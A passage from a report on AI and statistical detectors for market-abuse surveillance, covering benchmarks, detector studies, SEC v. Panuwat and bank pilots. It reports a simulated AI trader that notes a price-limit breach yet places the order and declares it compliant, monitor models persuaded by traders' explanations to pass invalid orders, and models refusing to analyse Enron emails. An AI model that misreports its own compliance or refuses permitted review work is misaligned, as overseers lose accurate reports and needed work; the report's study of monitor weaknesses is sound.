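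The fixed rules are a fairer comparison because they involved no training, although the people who wrote them also knew how the scenarios worked. The rules matched Claude Fable and Kimi, and beat GPT-6 Astra by about nine points and DeepSeek by about seven. On this evidence, a bank that replaced its spoofing or wash-trade rules with a general language model would gain little accuracy and pay more for each record. Deloitte also advises against using machine learning for simple wash-trade checks.

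### Account names and wording

The neutral identifiers made the task much harder. Luo and colleagues also ran the test on the same trades with the original account names, which revealed each account's role in the scenario. Replacing those names lowered F1 by 8 points for GPT-6 Astra, 10 for Kimi, 13.5 for Claude Fable and 18 for DeepSeek. Claude Fable's score of 83.5% with the names visible therefore overstated its skill at reading trades.

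The names on real accounts seldom reveal a scheme, but a model could still rely on them, or on a job title, desk or country that a bank's records may include. It could then flag a client for an unfamiliar name and pass over the same trades by a well-known fund. ReguBench did not test for this bias. A firm could easily do so by swapping the names on a set of past alerts and counting how many verdicts change.

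The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The researchers tested three of the models on two alternative prompts, which had the same content as the original but were reworded and reordered. One put the instructions for the answer before the trading records and the descriptions of manipulation after them. It cut Claude Fable's F1 by 8.1 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 3.4. The other prompt raised Claude Fable's F1 by 1.9 points. The remaining three differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Rewording a prompt can therefore change a model's performance even when the definition of spoofing stays the same, so a firm that lets compliance staff reword prompts needs to repeat its tests after each change.

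Adding the 17 measurements to the prompt did not help much either. Claude Fable's F1 fell by 3.5 points, and the other models' scores did not clearly change. Logistic regression did well with the same measurements, but the language models had not learned from labelled cases how to weigh them.

### The same scores at a realistic base rate

Half of the records on the panel are manipulative, which no real market comes close to. To estimate precision elsewhere, one first needs the false-positive rate. On a balanced panel with precision p and recall r, it is:

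f = r(1 − p) / p

For Claude Fable, this gives 0.753 × 0.249 / 0.751, or about 25%. If one record in 1,000 is manipulative, which is still 50 times the rate at the invented bank, the precision formula from the previous section gives the following results.

| Monitor | Implied false-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 25% | 0.3% | 330 |
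| Kimi K3 | 62% | 0.15% | 680 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48% | 0.16% | 620 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42% | 0.17% | 600 |
| Fixed rules | 18% | 0.4% | 250 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 0.9% | 110 |

These figures are approximate, because they combine averages over 45 groups, and they rest entirely on synthetic data. They may overstate the rate of false alarms, because every innocent record on the panel comes from a scenario that also contains manipulation, often a few lines away. Most records in a real market have no manipulation nearby, and a model might flag far fewer of them. But real manipulation may be harder to detect, because real manipulators try to hide, whereas the program that wrote these scenarios repeats the same few patterns.

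Even a perfect score on this panel would not show that a monitor was ready for live use. The panel contains only 450 innocent records, and by the rule of three, a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.7%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and with perfect recall, its precision could then be as low as 13%. The true upper limit on the false-positive rate is higher, because records from the same scenario resemble each other. A firm that wants to measure a very low false-positive rate needs many thousands of innocent records, which it has in abundance.

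### When the monitor reads the trader's explanation

Analysts who review an alert often have the trader's explanation, and a language model that drafts the closing note may read it too. Luo and colleagues used orders from ReguSim to test how such an explanation affects a monitor.

In ReguSim, a language model starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten simulated days. For each decision it submits an order with its reasons and a statement on compliance. A program then checks the order against the account's cash and holdings and the rules of the simulated market, and rejects any order that fails. On average it rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi. GPT-6 Astra's low figure partly reflects caution, since it submitted no orders in over 40% of sessions. Rejections were more common when the prompt described the trader as aggressive,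 rising from 9% to 29% for Kimi.

A model can explain a problem correctly and still place a bad order. In one session under a simplified version of Chinese trading rules, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, was given a share price of $118.10 after a previous close of $102.30. The rules allowed trades only within 10% of the previous close, or up to $112.53. The model wrote that the 15.4% rise was far beyond this limit, but then ordered a sale of 900 shares and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

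For the audit, the researchers took 256 orders by DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of which the program had rejected, and asked the four newer models whether each order should go through. In the first version of the audit, the models saw the rules, the state of the account and the order. In the second, they also saw the trader's reasons and compliance statement. The third added an instruction to check the order against cash, holdings and each applicable limit, and to compare the trader's factual claims with the account data.

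Claude Fable accepted 8 of the 128 invalid orders (6.25%) without the explanation and 19 (14.84%) with it. The instruction to check reduced this to 2 (1.56%). Claude Fable accepted all 128 valid orders in all three versions, so the reduction did not come from rejecting everything. The prompt had included the warning "Do not treat the trader's own rationale as authoritative" from the start, so a general warning was evidently less effective than a list of specific checks.

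With the explanation, GPT-6 Astra's rate of false acceptance rose by about three points, Kimi's fell by about two and DeepSeek's barely changed, but none of these changes was distinguishable from chance. At baseline, these three models accepted between 12% and 20% of invalid orders, more than Claude Fable did, and the checking instruction did not reliably help them. An earlier run with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the monitor found a larger effect, with false acceptance rising from 25% to 47%, but it used only 32 invalid orders, which the later audit reused.

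Nearly all the false acceptances involved orders for which the account lacked the cash or shares. Claude Fable accepted 6 of 32 such orders without the explanation and 18 with it. No model accepted an order that broke the price limit or the ban on reselling shares bought the same day. A monitor has to do arithmetic to catch an unaffordable order. For instance, 900 shares at $118.10 cost $106,290, more than an account holding $100,000 can pay. A monitor may be more inclined to rely on the trader's word when checking it takes a calculation. Ordinary software does this calculation without error, so a firm could run it first and give the language model the result. Three of the models accepted at most one invalid order when they saw the software's decision, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still accepted 17 of the 120 invalid orders for which it gave a usable answer.

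The audit covered rules that a program can check. Spoofing depends on intent, however, and account balances cannot disprove a trader's claim that he cancelled because the market moved. The experiment does not show how readily a monitor would accept that claim. A firm could test this by running the same closed alerts with and without the trader's explanation and examining every verdict that changes.

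### Detectors built for trading data

A language model reads an order record as text, while specialised detectors work directly on the numbers. Several of these detectors use the order book, the list of all unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Level one holds the orders at the best price, and deeper levels hold orders at prices further away. Spoofers like to place their orders at the deeper levels because orders there are less likely to trade by accident.

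Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, built a detector for spoofing spread over five levels of the order book. They inserted artificial manipulation into real order books for Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares from 2 January 2015. In a typical insertion, the spoofer places one genuine sell order, then 10 to 15 fake buy orders that together are five or six times the size of an average order. The genuine order trades within about 20 milliseconds, and the spoofer cancels the fake ones a fraction of a second later.

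The detector first compresses the five levels of the order book into a short list of numbers and combines it with measures such as the speed of cancellations. Contrastive training then pulls the numerical representations of normal sequences closer together and pushes those of manipulated sequences away from them. A final step flags sequences that lie far from the normal ones. The training set contained 1.24 million orders, of which 388 were manipulated. The best version reached 95.2% recall and 40.2% precision, compared with 73.3% and 23.8% for the same network without contrastive training or separate treatment of the order book.

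In that test, 5% of the orders were manipulated. The figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7.5%, so if only 1 in 1,000 orders were manipulated, precision would fall to about 1.3%. That is somewhat better than the precision of logistic regression on ReguBench, but the two tests are too different to rank the methods. Both tests share a weakness, which is that the detector learned from manipulation generated the same way as the manipulation in the test.

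Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, used no labels. They trained a small neural network on data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to predict how the price is likely to move in the second after a new order, given the order's size, its distance from the best price and the recent flow of other orders. To check a large buy order for spoofing, their detector compares the expected cost of selling a small amount without that order and the expected cost of selling it after placing the order. The second cost includes the risk that the large order will trade. If the large order would lower the expected cost of the sale, the detector marks it as suspicious.

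Over four days the detector marked 31% of the 8.6 million large orders, or about 2.7 million. That cannot be a count of spoofing. An order that would help a spoofer may come from a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell and often places orders at several prices. Fabre and Challet had no confirmed cases or trader identities, so they could not calculate precision or recall. But the marked orders sat deeper in the order book than other large orders, and larger price moves followed them, as one would expect if some were spoofs. The detector needs less than 100 microseconds per order, and its designers describe it as a possible first layer of a larger procedure.

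### Tests against regulators' own cases

Two other projects used real allegations. In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) tested a detector on Indian options on the BANKNIFTY index of bank shares. India's securities regulator had listed 18 days of alleged manipulation in a contested interim order. On most of those days, according to the regulator, trading pushed the index up quickly and then let it fall back, which benefited large options positions.

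The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce ordinary data and does badly on anything unusual. Chen and Hybinette trained it on one-minute price data from 2022, set its alert limit using 2023 and tested it on 2024. It raised alerts on 41 of 209 trading days, including all ten that the regulator had listed, for a precision of 24.4%. The true precision may be higher, because the regulator had examined only the 30 most profitable days in detail and never cleared the others. Six alternative models, some more complex, had precision between 19% and 27%, so a better algorithm alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

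Part of the difficulty is that the price record doesn't show why the price moved. The two highest-scoring days that the regulator had not listed were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India was learning the results of its general election. Manipulators can also use days when news moves prices as cover. In the regulator's main example, the alleged manipulation came after bank shares opened sharply lower on earnings news, so the buying looked like bargain hunting.

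Public prices can also hide manipulation. Selling that keeps a price from rising, for example, leaves little trace in the price. On 10 July 2024 the index was almost flat in the last hour, and some of the alternative models failed to flag the day. The regulator could see who was trading, and alleged that one group accounted for more than 35% of the market's volume in the related futures during that hour.

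The same approach worked only partly in an American case, in which the SEC alleged more than 1,000 pump-and-dump episodes in thinly traded shares. The speed of price changes was useless because the prices of such shares often jump. A score based on the shape of the move, a rise over ten minutes and a fall within five, did much better. For the two shares that Chen and Hybinette examined most closely, a randomly chosen day from the complaint scored higher than a randomly chosen day outside it 91% of the time for one share and 81% for the other.

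To detect insider trading, Neupane and Griva (2025), in *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach*, used the forms on which American company insiders report their own trades to the SEC. Their model combines hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Using 110 facts about the trade, the person and the company, it classified 97% of trades correctly. But half of the 3,984 trades were unlawful. If only 1 in 1,000 were, and the model made errors at the same 3% rate on lawful and unlawful trades, only about 3% of the trades it flagged would be unlawful. The data also cover only people who have to file these forms, so they would not include Tom, who bought Northmere shares on his sister's tip.

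*Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading*, a follow-up by Neupane, Griva and colleagues (2025), cites several comparisons in which tree-based models outperformed deep learning on tabular data. It also finds that whether the trader is a director is one of the most important factors in the classifications. Director status may help to rank trades for review, but it is poor evidence that a particular director used inside information.

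### Dividing the work

Specialised detectors are faster and cheaper for the first pass. The Coinbase data contained about 22 million orders a day. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, Claude Fable produced about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, per request. At that rate, assessing every order on that one exchange would take 11 billion tokens a day, and the results would arrive long after the trades. A numerical detector can score each order as it comes in, and FINRA already uses deep learning in its surveillance.

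Having a language model simply judge the detector's alerts again is not necessarily worthwhile. Suppose that logistic regression, performing as it did on ReguBench, screened a market in which one record in 1,000 was manipulative, and Claude Fable then judged the same few lines around each alert. If their errors were independent, precision would rise from 0.9% to just under 3%, but recall would fall from 90% to 68%. As in the example of the invented bank, overlapping errors would shrink the gain.

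A language model could contribute more by adding evidence that the detector lacked. Given an alert for 4 June 2024, it could find the election results, check whether the client usually trades on volatile days, and search the client's messages for a reason. Chen and Hybinette treat their alerts as priorities for review that need this kind of investigation, and they leave to future work a procedure for finding the cause of each unconfirmed alert.

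This division of work is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. ReguBench gave its monitors at most nine records and no news, client history or messages, so its low scores are little evidence of how well a language model would gather and weigh such material. The experiments still suggest some precautions. A firm could hide account names while the model assesses the trading pattern and reveal them only when it needs the client's history. It could also leave sums and limits to ordinary software, and have the model assess the trades before it reads the trader's explanation. These precautions would not catch a case like 10 July 2024 if the detector had raised no alert, so the firm would still need below-the-line checks.

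## Tests on messages, company filings and legal decisions

Language models should have their clearest advantage on text, but researchers have little suitable text to test them on. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well a language model finds confirmed market abuse in real traders' messages. Banks have reason to keep such messages private, and the ones prosecutors quote in court are the most incriminating. Luo and colleagues could label every manipulative record in their panel because a program had generated the records. Nobody has comparable labels for a bank's chats, so researchers have used old emails, invented messages, company filings and legal decisions instead.

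An insider-trading case requires more than finding a suspicious message. Someone has to notice that Maya's message to Tom about "that Northmere thing" may be a tip, and connect it with his purchase at another broker. To prove an offence, investigators must then show that Maya passed on material non-public information in breach of a duty, and that Tom traded on it. A model may do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others, and each public test covers at most one.

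### Old emails and invented messages

The best-known public collection of business messages comes from Enron, an American energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the staff's emails online during its investigation. *A survey of statistical network models* (2009) reports that the original release contained 619,446 messages and that researchers later produced a cleaned version with 200,399 messages from 158 people. The emails are genuine, but they came without labels for market abuse, so researchers would have to label them before calculating how many cases a model misses. They are also about 25 years old, and traders now use chat for much of their communication.

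*Scout* (2025), a digital forensics study, used language models to summarise the Enron emails, find links between people and look for unusual behaviour. The prompt included background on the Enron investigation, which a bank cannot give its model when nobody suspects anything yet. Some models treated the analysis of private emails as an invasion of privacy, and the researchers eventually chose Hermes 3, from Nous Research. If a bank's model refuses some messages in this way, the bank has to count them as unreviewed, or its recall figure will be too high.

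Other researchers invent the suspicious messages. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) concerns insider threats, meaning staff who steal data from their employer or damage its systems. It combines Enron emails with invented suspicious ones and uses a separate set of 33,716 emails labelled as spam or genuine. To test a different kind of business email, the researchers generated 2,000 messages from templates, 300 of them suspicious. Success on such data would be weak evidence that a system can detect insider trading, since a tip usually comes from someone the recipient knows and may contain only ordinary words.

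### Training a small detector from the rules

A firm without enough real training examples could generate artificial ones from the rules it has to enforce. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinGuard* for conversations with AI systems, such as a customer asking a bank's chatbot how to avoid money-laundering checks. A bank could adapt the training method to screen traders' messages, which FinGuard does not do.

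The researchers started with 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. A large language model extracted the prohibited conduct from each one, a clustering program grouped the results, and three financial experts revised the groups into 35 types of violation. The language model then wrote thousands of questions that someone planning a violation might ask, and disguised many of them. It rewrote each question as an innocent one with similar wording, so that "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Training on these pairs discourages a detector from reacting to single words the way a lexicon does. A bank could make similar pairs from messages, such as "Buy before Thursday's announcement" and "Don't buy before Thursday's announcement".

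Dou and colleagues used this material to train Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. In a second stage, called self-play, the model wrote new questions and classified them. It earned the highest reward for writing questions that it classified correctly about half the time, which kept the training examples from being too easy or too hard.

The test set contains 1,020 questions with answers, which experts labelled separately. The table gives F1 scores for several models and, for comparison, a program that flags everything.

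| Detector | F1 on questions (%) | F1 on answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| FinGuard without self-play | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |

Flagging every question as a violation scores well because 72.9% of the questions were violations, and only the fully trained FinGuard scored higher. FinGuard's result on answers is more impressive because only 30.9% of the answers were violations. But the same process generated the training and test questions, as in ReguBench, so FinGuard may have learned some patterns specific to the model that wrote them.

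The mix of cases also affects comparisons between types of violation. FinGuard scored 96.3% on questions about data security and 82.1% on corruption. Dou and colleagues suggest that this is because clear procedural rules are easier to apply than rules that depend on intent and context. However, 95.5% of the data-security questions were violations, so flagging them all would have scored 97.7%, slightly more than FinGuard did. On corruption, FinGuard did better than this tactic, which would have scored about 76%.

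The researchers also adapted the detector to ten policy documents from outside its training data, without hand-labelled examples. On 100 new questions that experts had written from those documents, F1 rose from 68.4% to 93.6%. All 100 were violations, so precision was automatically 100%, and the F1 scores mean that the detector caught 52 violations before adaptation and 88 after. A bank could apparently train a small detector on a new policy using only the policy's text. It would still have to test the detector on innocent messages, because a detector that simply flagged more messages of every kind would also have improved on this test.

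### Linking text to trading

Adusumilli, Islam and colleagues (2024) combined text with market data in *Leveraging Large Language Models and Deep Learning for Detecting Illegal Insider Trading*. They collected 10,326 press releases about SEC litigation from 1995 to 2023 and trained several classifiers to pick out the ones about insider trading. The best was FinBERT, a model pre-trained on financial documents, which reached 99% precision and 94% recall.

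The SEC writes its press releases after it has brought a case, which made them easy to classify. Phrases such as "illegal profits" and "prior to the announcement" counted heavily towards the classifier's decisions, but people who trade on tips don't usually call their profits illegal in their own messages. The labels also meant that a classifier could do well largely by looking for the word "insider". Adusumilli and colleagues treated every release without that word as unrelated to insider trading, and had two language models check the rest, with manual review of unclear cases.

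The second part of the study looked for suspicious trading in ten companies involved in known cases. The researchers forecast each company's daily share and option volumes from past volumes and the mood of tweets about the company. They then compared the forecast share volumes with ten patterns associated with insider trading, using a method that stretches or compresses time to find the best match and measures the distance between the two curves. They counted 4,612 matches with a distance limit of 3. For Alphabet, the only comparison company, they report no matches, but they used a stricter limit of 2.2, which makes the results hard to compare. The study gives no precision or recall for this stage.

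Even a correct match would identify only a company and a date, not who had inside information. Adusumilli and colleagues cite an estimate that illegal insider trading occurs in about 20% of mergers and acquisitions. If unusual trading volume in Northmere led a broker to investigate, the broker would still have to distinguish Tom from everyone else who bought the shares that week.

### SEC v. Panuwat

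Surveillance is harder when a person with inside information about one company trades in another. Lawyers call this shadow trading. The SEC brought its first shadow-trading case against Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. On 18 August 2016, Medivation's chief executive emailed him that Pfizer would probably buy the company soon. Seven minutes later, Panuwat bought call options on Incyte, another drug company. A call option is the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises. Incyte's shares rose 7.7% when Pfizer and Medivation announced the takeover, and Panuwat made about $107,000.

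The email's wording would have been of little use to a surveillance model, because a chief executive telling a senior colleague about a deal is normal business. The email did not have to mention Incyte to be useful to Panuwat, and the link to his trade came from other evidence. According to *SEC Wins Shadow Trading Trial But Court Will Get a Second Look*, an article by the law firm Patterson Belknap, Panuwat argued that the SEC had only the timing of the trade and some analyst presentations that named Incyte as one of Medivation's peers, and that a jury could infer intent from these only by speculating.

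The SEC also had to prove a breach of duty. According to the law firm Proskauer, the SEC relied on three sources for that duty: Medivation's insider trading policy, a confidentiality agreement that Panuwat had signed, and the general duty of an employee entrusted with confidential information. Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* explains that the trial court required proof that he had knowingly misused the information for trading. The SEC did not have to prove that he knew Medivation prohibited trades in Incyte.

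A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. The court ordered him to pay $321,197, the maximum penalty of three times his profit, but refused to bar him from serving as a director or officer of a public company, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which heard arguments on 11 June 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. Part of the dispute is over a sentence in Medivation's policy that banned trading on inside information in the shares of "another publicly traded company", followed by a list that included competitors, customers and partners. The SEC treats the list as examples, while Panuwat says that it is complete and does not cover Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes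 one judge who called the SEC's interpretation a "stretch" and another who doubted several of Panuwat's arguments. The firm expects that Panuwat could at most win a new trial.

If the verdict stands, banks will want a reliable way to choose which similar companies to monitor. Suppose Maya's bank is advising on 100 takeovers and monitors trading in each target company. If it also monitored ten similar companies for each deal, it would be watching up to 1,100 companies. True cases would probably not grow elevenfold, so the base rate would fall and a larger share of the alerts would be false.

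### The shadow-trading experiment

Wilson, MacKay and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?*, tested whether a language model could identify shadow trading targets from public filings. They studied 30 takeovers announced between 2015 and 2023, ten of drug companies and five each in consumer staples, technology, cars and finance. For each one, they took the section of the takeover target's annual report in which managers discuss results and prospects.

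In the first stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model released in February 2026, received this section and named ten similar listed companies. The prompt included an instruction to ignore anything that happened after the announcement. The model could use Google Search to check that the companies were listed at the time.

In the second stage, with search switched off, Gemini received the same section from each similar company's report and scored how closely the company resembled the target. Products and technology made up 40% of the score, finances 30%, and risks and markets 30%. The researchers then calculated each company's abnormal return on the day of the announcement, which is the change in its share price minus the change in a fund that tracks its sector. Incyte's abnormal return was 5.04%, which implies that the drug-sector fund gained about 2.7% that day.

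If similar companies gain more from a takeover announcement, the two rankings should agree. Wilson and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For n companies without ties, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

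For example, if the companies ranked first, second and third for similarity came first, third and second for returns, the squared differences in rank would add up to 2 and the correlation would be 0.5.

Some companies lacked filings or share prices, which left 217 observations. The correlation across all of them was +0.07. When the researchers randomly shuffled the returns among the companies in each takeover, 37% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least that far from zero (p = 0.37). The 30 separate correlations averaged +0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to +0.18. Even at the top of that range, the similarity ranking would account for only about 3% of the variation in the ranking of returns.

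Wilson and colleagues also judged each takeover individually and found that 14 supported the idea that similar companies gain more, 12 contradicted it and 4 were ambiguous. These labels are weaker evidence than the correlation, because the researchers assigned them after seeing the returns and had no fixed rule for difficult cases. For instance, they counted Amazon's purchase of Whole Foods as support because shares in the most similar companies fell further than the others, presumably because investors feared a stronger competitor.

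The takeovers that fit the theory may have done so by chance. With about seven companies per takeover, random shuffling would give the separate correlations a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual figure was 0.35. Only one takeover, AbbVie's purchase of ImmunoGen, had a correlation that was statistically significant by itself, and chance would produce one or two among 30.

In the original case, Gemini ranked Incyte third, behind the drug companies Tesaro and Exelixis. All three gained more than their sector, but Puma Biotechnology, which Gemini had ranked ninth, gained the most. The correlation for that takeover was −0.10. In the workshop abstract of *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?*, the researchers wrote that this case validated their method. In the longer version, they call it only a sanity check, partly because Gemini may have learned the connection between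 Medivation and Incyte from the wide press coverage of the case since 2021.

### How far the result reaches

Wilson and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the assumption that an insider could tell in advance which shares are off-limits. They also apply the finding to the constitutional dispute over the Consolidated Audit Trail, the national database of American orders and trades. But the experiment has several weaknesses that could have hidden a real link.

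The test's most important limitation is that it compared similar companies only with one another. Gemini had already chosen about ten close peers from thousands of listed companies, and the correlation measured whether the closest of them gained more than the rest, not whether the group gained more than unrelated companies. When the bank BB&T announced its merger with SunTrust, all the similar banks rose, regardless of rank. Wilson and colleagues counted this as evidence against the theory, but a watchlist of all those banks would have worked well that day. Subtracting the sector's return also removes any gain the announcement brought to the whole sector.

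The researchers did not compare Gemini with a simpler method, such as using industry codes or choosing companies at random from the same sector. As they acknowledge, this means they cannot tell whether the filings lack the relevant information, Gemini failed to extract it, or one-day returns are too noisy to predict. They also tested each takeover only once, with one model. If scores vary between runs, that randomness would have pushed the correlation towards zero.

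The researchers also asked Gemini for takeovers similar to Pfizer's purchase of Medivation, then selected 30 that met their criteria. These deals are probably well known, and Gemini's training data may have included how other companies' shares reacted to them. That information would more likely have raised the correlation than lowered it, so it does not explain the weak result, but it makes the identification of Incyte less impressive. A better test would use takeovers announced after the model's training ended.

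Similarity between filings is also only one measure of what the SEC calls economic linkage. A supplier may depend on a customer whose report is very different from its own, and two similar companies may react in opposite ways if the takeover strengthens a competitor of one of them. An insider also knows more than the annual report reveals. The presentations that named Incyte as a peer were evidence that Panuwat had a particular reason to think of it. A bank has similar material in its deal files. A model that searched those files for companies named alongside the target might produce a better watchlist than one that compared public filings, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

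The case also shows that a search filter based on a court's description of a company can exclude that company. The trial court called Medivation and Incyte "mid-cap" companies but gave no size range for the term. Investors often use it for companies worth $2 billion to $10 billion. Incyte, whose options Panuwat bought, was worth $14.3 billion on the day before the announcement, so a program that searched for mid-cap cancer-drug companies by that definition would have excluded it.

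### Extracting the elements of an offence

After investigators connect a person, information and a trade, they still have to apply the law to the facts. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this task in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, using 1,389 Chinese insider-trading documents from 2005 to 2024. The documents come from China's securities regulator, top prosecutors' office and supreme court.

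The researchers recorded an average of 43 facts for each document. These include what the inside information was, when it came into existence and became public, how the person learned of it, when they traded and how much they gained, along with the legal provisions and the penalty. A record of Tom's case would contain the planned bid, Thursday's announcement, Maya as the source, Monday's purchase and the £70,000 gain. Graduate law students annotated more than 900 of the cases. They first had to reach 95% agreement with a professor's annotations in a pilot of 50 cases. Two students worked on each case independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

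In the extraction test, models had to fill in these facts from the document's text. Yu and colleagues reported coverage, the share of required fields that a model filled in, and accuracy, the share of those entries that were correct. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the share of required facts that the model got right.

| Model | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) | Required facts correct, estimate (%) |
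|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 72.4 | 52 |
| o1-mini | 65.0 | 76.5 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 50 |

The best reported accuracy, 77.4%, therefore overstates how complete the extracted records were. Dates, names and amounts had to match exactly, while descriptions only had to be similar enough in meaning. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

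A second test gave the models a description of the case and asked for a full legal analysis. The researchers measured how many of the experts' facts and legal steps appeared in each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini did best, at 72.5%. They also had a DeepSeek model grade each answer for logic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% on logic but covered only 65.8% of the experts' points. An analysis can therefore be well organised and convincing but omit about a third of what a lawyer would need, and a busy reviewer may not notice.

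Giving the models a legal checklist had mixed results. In the experts' version, the models had to work through the origin of the information, the person's awareness of it, the trades, the gains, the law and the penalty. With it, GPT-4o's coverage of the experts' points rose from 66.1% to 71.8%, but coverage by QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in steps, fell from 65.7% to 55.5%. A bank that writes such a checklist for its own model should compare results with and without it.

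In one case, an official at a Shenzhen company reviewed a confidential plan on 7 December 2007 and bought 83,700 shares in the company it concerned on 11 December. The plan became public a week later. Without the checklist, DeepSeek-R1 applied the 2005 version of the securities law, which was in force at the time. With the checklist, its analysis was neatly ordered but wrongly applied the 2019 version. The ordinary software that a firm might use to check sums could also catch this kind of mistake by comparing the trade date with the dates on which each version of the law took effect.

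These decisions already set out who knew what and when, because investigators had spent months establishing it. An analyst with a new alert has no such account, and the date Tom learned of the bid may be the hardest fact to establish. The scores also do not measure how often a model would find an innocent trader liable. A bank could build a more realistic test from its own past investigations by giving a model only the messages, trades and deal records available on the day of each alert. The test would need to include people investigators had cleared, and to score separately whether the model noticed the message, found the right trade and identified which legal elements still lacked evidence.

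## What banks and vendors report about systems in use

A bank could test a language model on its own past investigations, but none appears to have published the results. Public information about systems in use comes from interviews, product announcements and surveys, most of which involve a company that sells surveillance software. These sources describe fairly well what firms are trying and how far they have got, but they include almost no error rates.

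### Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Nomura

Deutsche Bank is developing a language model with Google Cloud to spot anomalies in orders, trades and market moves. Bernd Leukert, the bank's head of technology, described the project in Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank and Google Build AI Agents to Patrol Trading*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the system will pass anomalies to a compliance officer for investigation. The bank also plans to monitor traders' and salespeople's communications for unusual actions, such as forwarding confidential information to a personal email address. Ordinary software can recognise a personal address, so a language model would mainly help judge whether the information is confidential.

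Neither company appears to have announced a launch since February 2026. *Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services*, a Google Cloud product page from August 2026, names Deutsche Bank as a customer, but the product is still "in preview" and its example uses, such as credit research, do not include trade surveillance. Deutsche Bank already runs live trade surveillance on Google's cloud. Google Cloud says the bank's compliance technology team collects data from front-office systems and runs set calculations on it, which alert a compliance officer to suspicious patterns. These calculations resemble the threshold rules that banks have long used.

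In September 2023, Deutsche Bank was testing Google tools that looked for signs of misconduct in the tone of traders' phone calls, but it would not say when it might start using them, according to InvestmentNews' *Can AI detect misconduct by rogue traders?* (2023).

Goldman Sachs is exploring AI agents for surveillance, but its plans are less specific. Bloomberg wrote that the bank was "looking to" the technology. AI News ran the headline *Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank test agentic AI for trade surveillance*, which suggests that Goldman has a pilot. Bloomberg's wording does not support that, and the AI News article itself describes Goldman as exploring agents and says that compliance staff still review flagged cases.

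Nomura's project is only a proposal. PYMNTS reports that Nomura and an unnamed global bank were considering training surveillance models together and possibly exchanging ideas with a regulator. Executives thought this could reduce false positives by up to 40% and save up to $5 million a year. At the invented bank with 10,000 false alerts a day, a 40% cut would leave 6,000 and raise precision from 0.18% to 0.30%.

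Joint training could help because each bank has few confirmed cases to learn from, but it would not by itself let one bank search another's records. If Maya's bank and Tom's broker trained a model together, the broker still could not read Maya's messages.

### Bloomberg Vault's models for defined risks

Bloomberg Vault, which archives and monitors firms' communications, already offers clients language-model features. A-Team Insight's *Bloomberg Vault Adds AI Models for Insider Dealing and Personal Trading Surveillance* describes two new models. The first looks for messages suggesting that someone has improperly obtained, shared or used material non-public information. The second looks for messages about employees' own trades and investment accounts, including possible breaches of their firm's rules. The second model might therefore flag a message such as "Let's put it through my wife's account"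 even if the sender never mentions a deal.

Each model covers one defined risk and comes with documents on how Bloomberg built it and what it should flag. This makes the models easier to test, because a client can plant invented tips for one and messages about undisclosed accounts for the other.

Bloomberg applies large language models after the first model has run, to make the alerts more relevant and reduce false positives. As with the invented bank's two-stage filter, a buyer would need to know the recall of both stages together.

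A-Team Insight gives no error rates. It quotes a compliance associate at Impax Asset Management, a Bloomberg client, who said Bloomberg's models had "substantially improved alert quality and reduced false positives". Since Bloomberg was only just introducing the two new models, the comment probably refers to its older ones.

### Linking chats to prediction-market bets

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Suppose Maya, instead of tipping Tom, spends $5,000 on contracts that pay $1 each if Northmere receives a takeover bid this year. At 10 cents each, she gets 50,000 contracts, which pay $50,000 after Thursday's announcement. A system that monitors only share trades would miss her purchase.

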